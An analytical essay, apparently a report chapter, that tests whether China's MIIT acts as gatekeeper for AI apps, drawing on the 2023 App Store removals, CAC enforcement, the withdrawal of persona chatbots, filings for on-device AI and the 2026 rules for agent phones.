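Hosts and stores must turn away an app that has no MIIT number, so it is easy to conclude that the ministry is the gatekeeper for AI apps in China. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- No AI app reaches the public without the MIIT's clearance.
- The MIIT can withhold that clearance.
- The MIIT withholds it for reasons to do with AI.

A ministry that clears every app still has little control over AI if it can refuse only incomplete forms. The best evidence comes from AI products that a store removed or a company withdrew, because we can ask whose requirement led to each removal or withdrawal.

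### The removals of August 2023

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the interim measures on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps with ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store. The figure comes from the analytics platform Qimai, as cited in Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. The apps included ChatGAi Plus, a chatbot and translation tool that ranked ninth among the store's paid apps, and OpenCat, which ran on ChatGPT. Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot that the Chinese company iFlytek had launched a month earlier.

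Zhenlu Zuo, one of OpenCat's developers, posted a screenshot of a letter in which Apple said the app included content that was illegal in China. According to Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store*, Apple added that the government was tightening its regulation of deep synthesis and generative AI. Apple said such technology needed permits, including a licence from the MIIT, and that OpenCat was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permits to operate in China".

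Apple did not name the licence, and none of the clearances fits its description exactly. It can't have meant the app filing, because the ministry's notice was not yet public. The deep synthesis rules require an algorithm filing, but that goes to the CAC. The generative AI filing also goes to the CAC, and the measures behind it were not yet in force. The remaining candidate is the ICP licence, which the MIIT issues and a paid app needs, but it comes from Decree 292, not the deep synthesis rules. Apple may have confused the two systems, which would be understandable because the MIIT co-signed the AI rules.

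It is also unclear who needed the licence. Read literally, the letter's objection was that ChatGPT lacked permits, so a licence for OpenCat would not have solved the problem. OpenAI could not easily have obtained the permits either, given the limits on foreign companies.

Spark's quick return suggests that a licence was not the obstacle in every case. The app was back the next morning, and iFlytek told investors that it had been updated. The telecom regulator has up to 60 days to decide on a licence, so iFlytek is very unlikely to have obtained one overnight. More likely, it already had whatever licence it needed, and the update fixed something else. TechNode cited a Chinese report in which a source close to the regulators blamed the removals on how the apps collected and used data. But the same source expected the apps to be gone for a long time, which was wrong for Spark. Baidu's ERNIE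 Bot stayed in the store throughout, perhaps because only people with an invitation code could use it.

According to TechNode, Apple attributed the removals to orders from the Chinese government, without naming an agency. The letter is therefore good evidence that Apple treated a missing MIIT licence as a reason to remove an AI app, but weak evidence that the ministry asked it to. The episode also suggests that the MIIT did not control which AI apps reached the public at that time. If the apps did lack a necessary licence, they had still reached Chinese users, and one had made the top ten.

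### Apple's declarations for AI apps

According to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026), Apple has added a separate AI compliance page to the website where developers submit their apps. The page covers apps in mainland China that offer generated or synthetic content, such as chatbots, image and video generators, and tools for editing voices or faces. It also covers features that need a security assessment. New apps must supply the information when they are submitted, and existing ones have until 31 January 2027.

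TechNode's report mentions only "filing information", but this most likely means the algorithm filing and the generative AI filing or registration, because the other documents point to the CAC's procedures. Apple accepts records and reports of a security assessment, which the generative AI measures require for services that can influence public opinion. It may also ask developers who use another company's technology for an authorisation or usage agreement, which would suit an app that calls a filed model. Nothing in the description resembles an ICP licence, and Apple already asks for the MIIT's app filing number elsewhere in the submission process.

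If that reading is right, Apple now wants documents that the CAC's rules require for AI apps, whereas in 2023 it told developers they needed a licence from the MIIT. The new page could also affect foreign developers more than the app filing has. Apple reportedly still lets them publish without an app filing number, but TechNode mentions no such exception for the AI declarations.

### Enforcement by the CAC

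Local CAC offices have also had AI apps removed. In November 2025 the Shanghai office reported on a campaign against "AI abuse", according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. The office had guided local app stores to remove 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules. It also reinspected 26 websites that it had earlier told to take down AI functions, and penalised three sites that had refused to comply, its first penalties under the generative AI measures.

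Five other sites were first-time offenders. Some had skipped the required security assessment, and others offered to ghostwrite academic papers. The office did not penalize them, but told them to remove the functions and advised them on how to file. In Bird & Bird's account, the telecom regulator had no part in any of this. The 54 removals also weaken the argument that the MIIT is important because it controls the app stores, since the stores carry out the CAC's requests too.

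The CAC's rules can also change a product without removing the app. On 4 July 2026, Alibaba's assistant Qianwen and ByteDance's Doubao told users that they would no longer be able to build or chat with custom AI characters from 15 July, the day new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. People used these characters for role-play, language learning and writing, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Tencent also withdrew its AI companions, according to Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026).

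The rules forbid services to manipulate users' feelings in ways that lead to poor decisions, or to encourage extreme emotions and unhealthy habits in minors. Services must warn users against relying on them too much, and may not aim to replace social interaction. The CAC's December 2025 draft, which Bird & Bird describes, was more detailed. It required a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI for emotional companionship. It also barred services from simulating an elderly user's relatives.

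None of these provisions bans custom characters outright, so the companies may have decided that removing them was easier than policing them. The pressure came from rules about how an AI behaves towards its users, and the MIIT's app filing has no field for that. ByteDance could remove the characters from Doubao without changing its filing, and the filing would not have stopped it from adding them. ByteDance has since encouraged users to move to a separate app for AI characters and stories. That app needs its own MIIT number, which does not affect what the characters may say.

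### AI built into phones

Phone makers can build a language model into the phone itself, so users don't download a separate app. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, had completed the generative AI filing, according to 新京报's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). The other six came from Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and ZTE, according to 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026). Apple filed through a subsidiary in Shanghai. The CAC added three more services on 23 September, including YOYO Claw, according to 网信中国's *关于发布3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

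The MIIT's app filing is poorly suited to these services. Phone makers cannot pre-install an unfiled app, but a feature of the operating system isn't obviously an app, and software that works entirely offline is usually exempt. The CAC's filing still applies because it covers the AI service, however users obtain it.

The ministry also controls phones through its network access licence, which telecom devices need to connect to public networks. In late August 2026 the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which comes with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, became the first "AI agent" phone to get this licence. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as ordering food through a delivery app. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reported that the next approvals, on 29 September, went to three models in Honor's Magic 9 series and the STEPX Neo.

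On 6 November the MIIT published a notice setting requirements for phones, tablets and wearables with a pre-installed agent. According to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the maker must show during network access testing that the agent works properly with the device. The device must also undergo a fraud risk assessment and a test of its fraud defences. If the device changes significantly after approval, the maker must report the change to the ministry and have the device tested as required.

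The ministry also reviews upgrades to the built-in agent. The phone maker has to submit a plan covering the timing, scale, users affected and safeguards, according to Shanghai Securities News. People's Daily Online reports that the maker must then report on the results, and that the ministry consults experts before the maker may formally offer the upgrade to users. By contrast, a company can probably replace the model behind a chatbot filed under the app rules without telling the ministry.

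The MIIT applies these AI-specific requirements itself. They differ from the CAC's tests, which cover a model's training data and answers. According to Xinhua, the notice covers the agent's use of permissions, communications, network and data security, users' rights and the way the agent carries out tasks. An agent phone can therefore fall under both regulators, the CAC for what the model generates and the MIIT for what the agent does on the device.

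It is less clear how often the ministry would refuse. Yicai Global reported only approvals, and all five phones got theirs before the November notice. Zhu Keli, who heads a research institute on the new economy, told People's Daily Online that the industry had lacked a uniform standard for market entry. Zhu expected slightly higher costs at first and fewer shoddy products in the long run.

### Agents that operate other apps

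An agent that books a taxi or pays a bill acts through apps that other companies have filed. Each app may have a filing number, but the ministry learns nothing from it about an agent that controls the app from outside. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made a similar point at a conference in November 2026. Wu argued that apps were fairly easy to regulate because the authorities could decide whether a store might list them. Agents keep learning and can call on other agents, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

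In May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the MIIT jointly issued opinions setting out the government's general policy on agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises them from an account in the magazine Caixin. The opinions distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say, and an agent may not exceed its authorisation. The opinions also call for technical standards, including a protocol for connecting agents, and for work on a platform where agents could register.

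China Policy's summary does not divide these tasks among the three bodies, and it lists no new licence for the MIIT to issue. The standards and the network plans are closest to the MIIT's usual work. If the registration platform goes ahead and the MIIT runs it, the ministry would have a record of agents themselves, which it doesn't get from the app filing. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads the opinions as support for the government's wider plan to spread AI through the economy, aimed mainly at public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms.

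The ministry has already done much of the work on standards. According to Xinhua, an MIIT official said the ministry had brought together more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to write seven national standards, which came out in June 2026. They cover matters such as how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. Yicai gives their number as GB/Z 185—2026, and the prefix GB/Z marks guidance documents, not mandatory standards. But under the November notice, makers are to follow them when giving each agent on a device a unique identity code, so the guidance is becoming part of the ministry's device rules.

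The same notice gives app stores a role in regulating agents. Stores must encourage app developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps. An agent may not force access to an app without that consent. Stores also may not offer an agent to users whose phones it doesn't support, and they must either have unsafe or untested agents corrected or remove them. This gives the MIIT some influence over agents that users download, as well as those preinstalled on phones.

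### Websites and downloadable models

A chatbot on a website needs no app filing, and no app store reviews it. If its server is in mainland China, it needs an ICP filing, which contains nothing about AI. Bird & Bird's account of the Shanghai campaign does not mention whether the penalised websites had one. Either way, the filing requirement did not keep them from reaching the public, which counts against the MIIT as a gatekeeper for AI. A site hosted abroad doesn't go through the filing at all. The authorities can block access to it, but they do that by controlling network traffic, not through licensing.

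The MIIT's rules apply even less to downloadable models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. A mainland website that offers the download needs an ICP filing like any other site. But someone who runs the model privately isn't providing a service to the public, so under the rules described so far they don't need clearance from either regulator. The requirements apply again when a company uses the model to build a public chatbot.

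Some companies sell machines with a model already installed, for customers to run on their own premises. In November 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, which also wrote the technical requirements for the generative AI filing, proposed security guidelines for these machines. According to Bird & Bird, the guidelines would cover companies that develop, make, install or use the machines. Here too, the proposed controls concern the product's security and do not depend on an internet licence.

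### How well the gatekeeper claim holds up

The claim that no AI app reaches the public without going through the MIIT is nearly true of connected apps that Chinese companies offer through mainland stores. It is not true of offline apps, websites hosted abroad, or foreign apps that Apple sells without a filing number. It may not be true of AI features in a phone's operating system either, although the phone itself needs a network access licence.

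The ministry can probably withhold its clearance. It can refuse an ICP licence if a company doesn't meet the conditions, and without that licence the company can't lawfully charge for a chatbot. Officials have less choice over the app filing, although the ministry can change the form. The lawyer You Yunting considers the filing to be in effect an approval, and the best support for this view is that hosts and app stores must turn away any app without a filing number.

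The exclusion of foreign companies is harder to interpret. Most of them effectively cannot get the MIIT's licence, which would keep a service like ChatGPT out even if its answers satisfied the censors. But the limit on foreign ownership predates chatbots and also applies to other online businesses. ChatGPT would need the CAC's clearance too, so removing the limit would probably not be enough to let it in.

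The evidence is weakest for the claim that the ministry uses its internet licence or app filing to block apps because of their AI. The closest case is Apple's 2023 letter, but it probably concerned a general business licence, and Apple may have had the wrong regulator. In Shanghai and in the withdrawal of custom characters, the requirements came from AI rules that the CAC drafted or enforced. The ministry could still act on AI grounds by adding a question about AI to its form or by closing a service for prohibited output, but none of these cases shows it doing either. The ministry's agent rules do set conditions for AI, but mainly through device licensing, which is separate from the ICP licence and the app filing.
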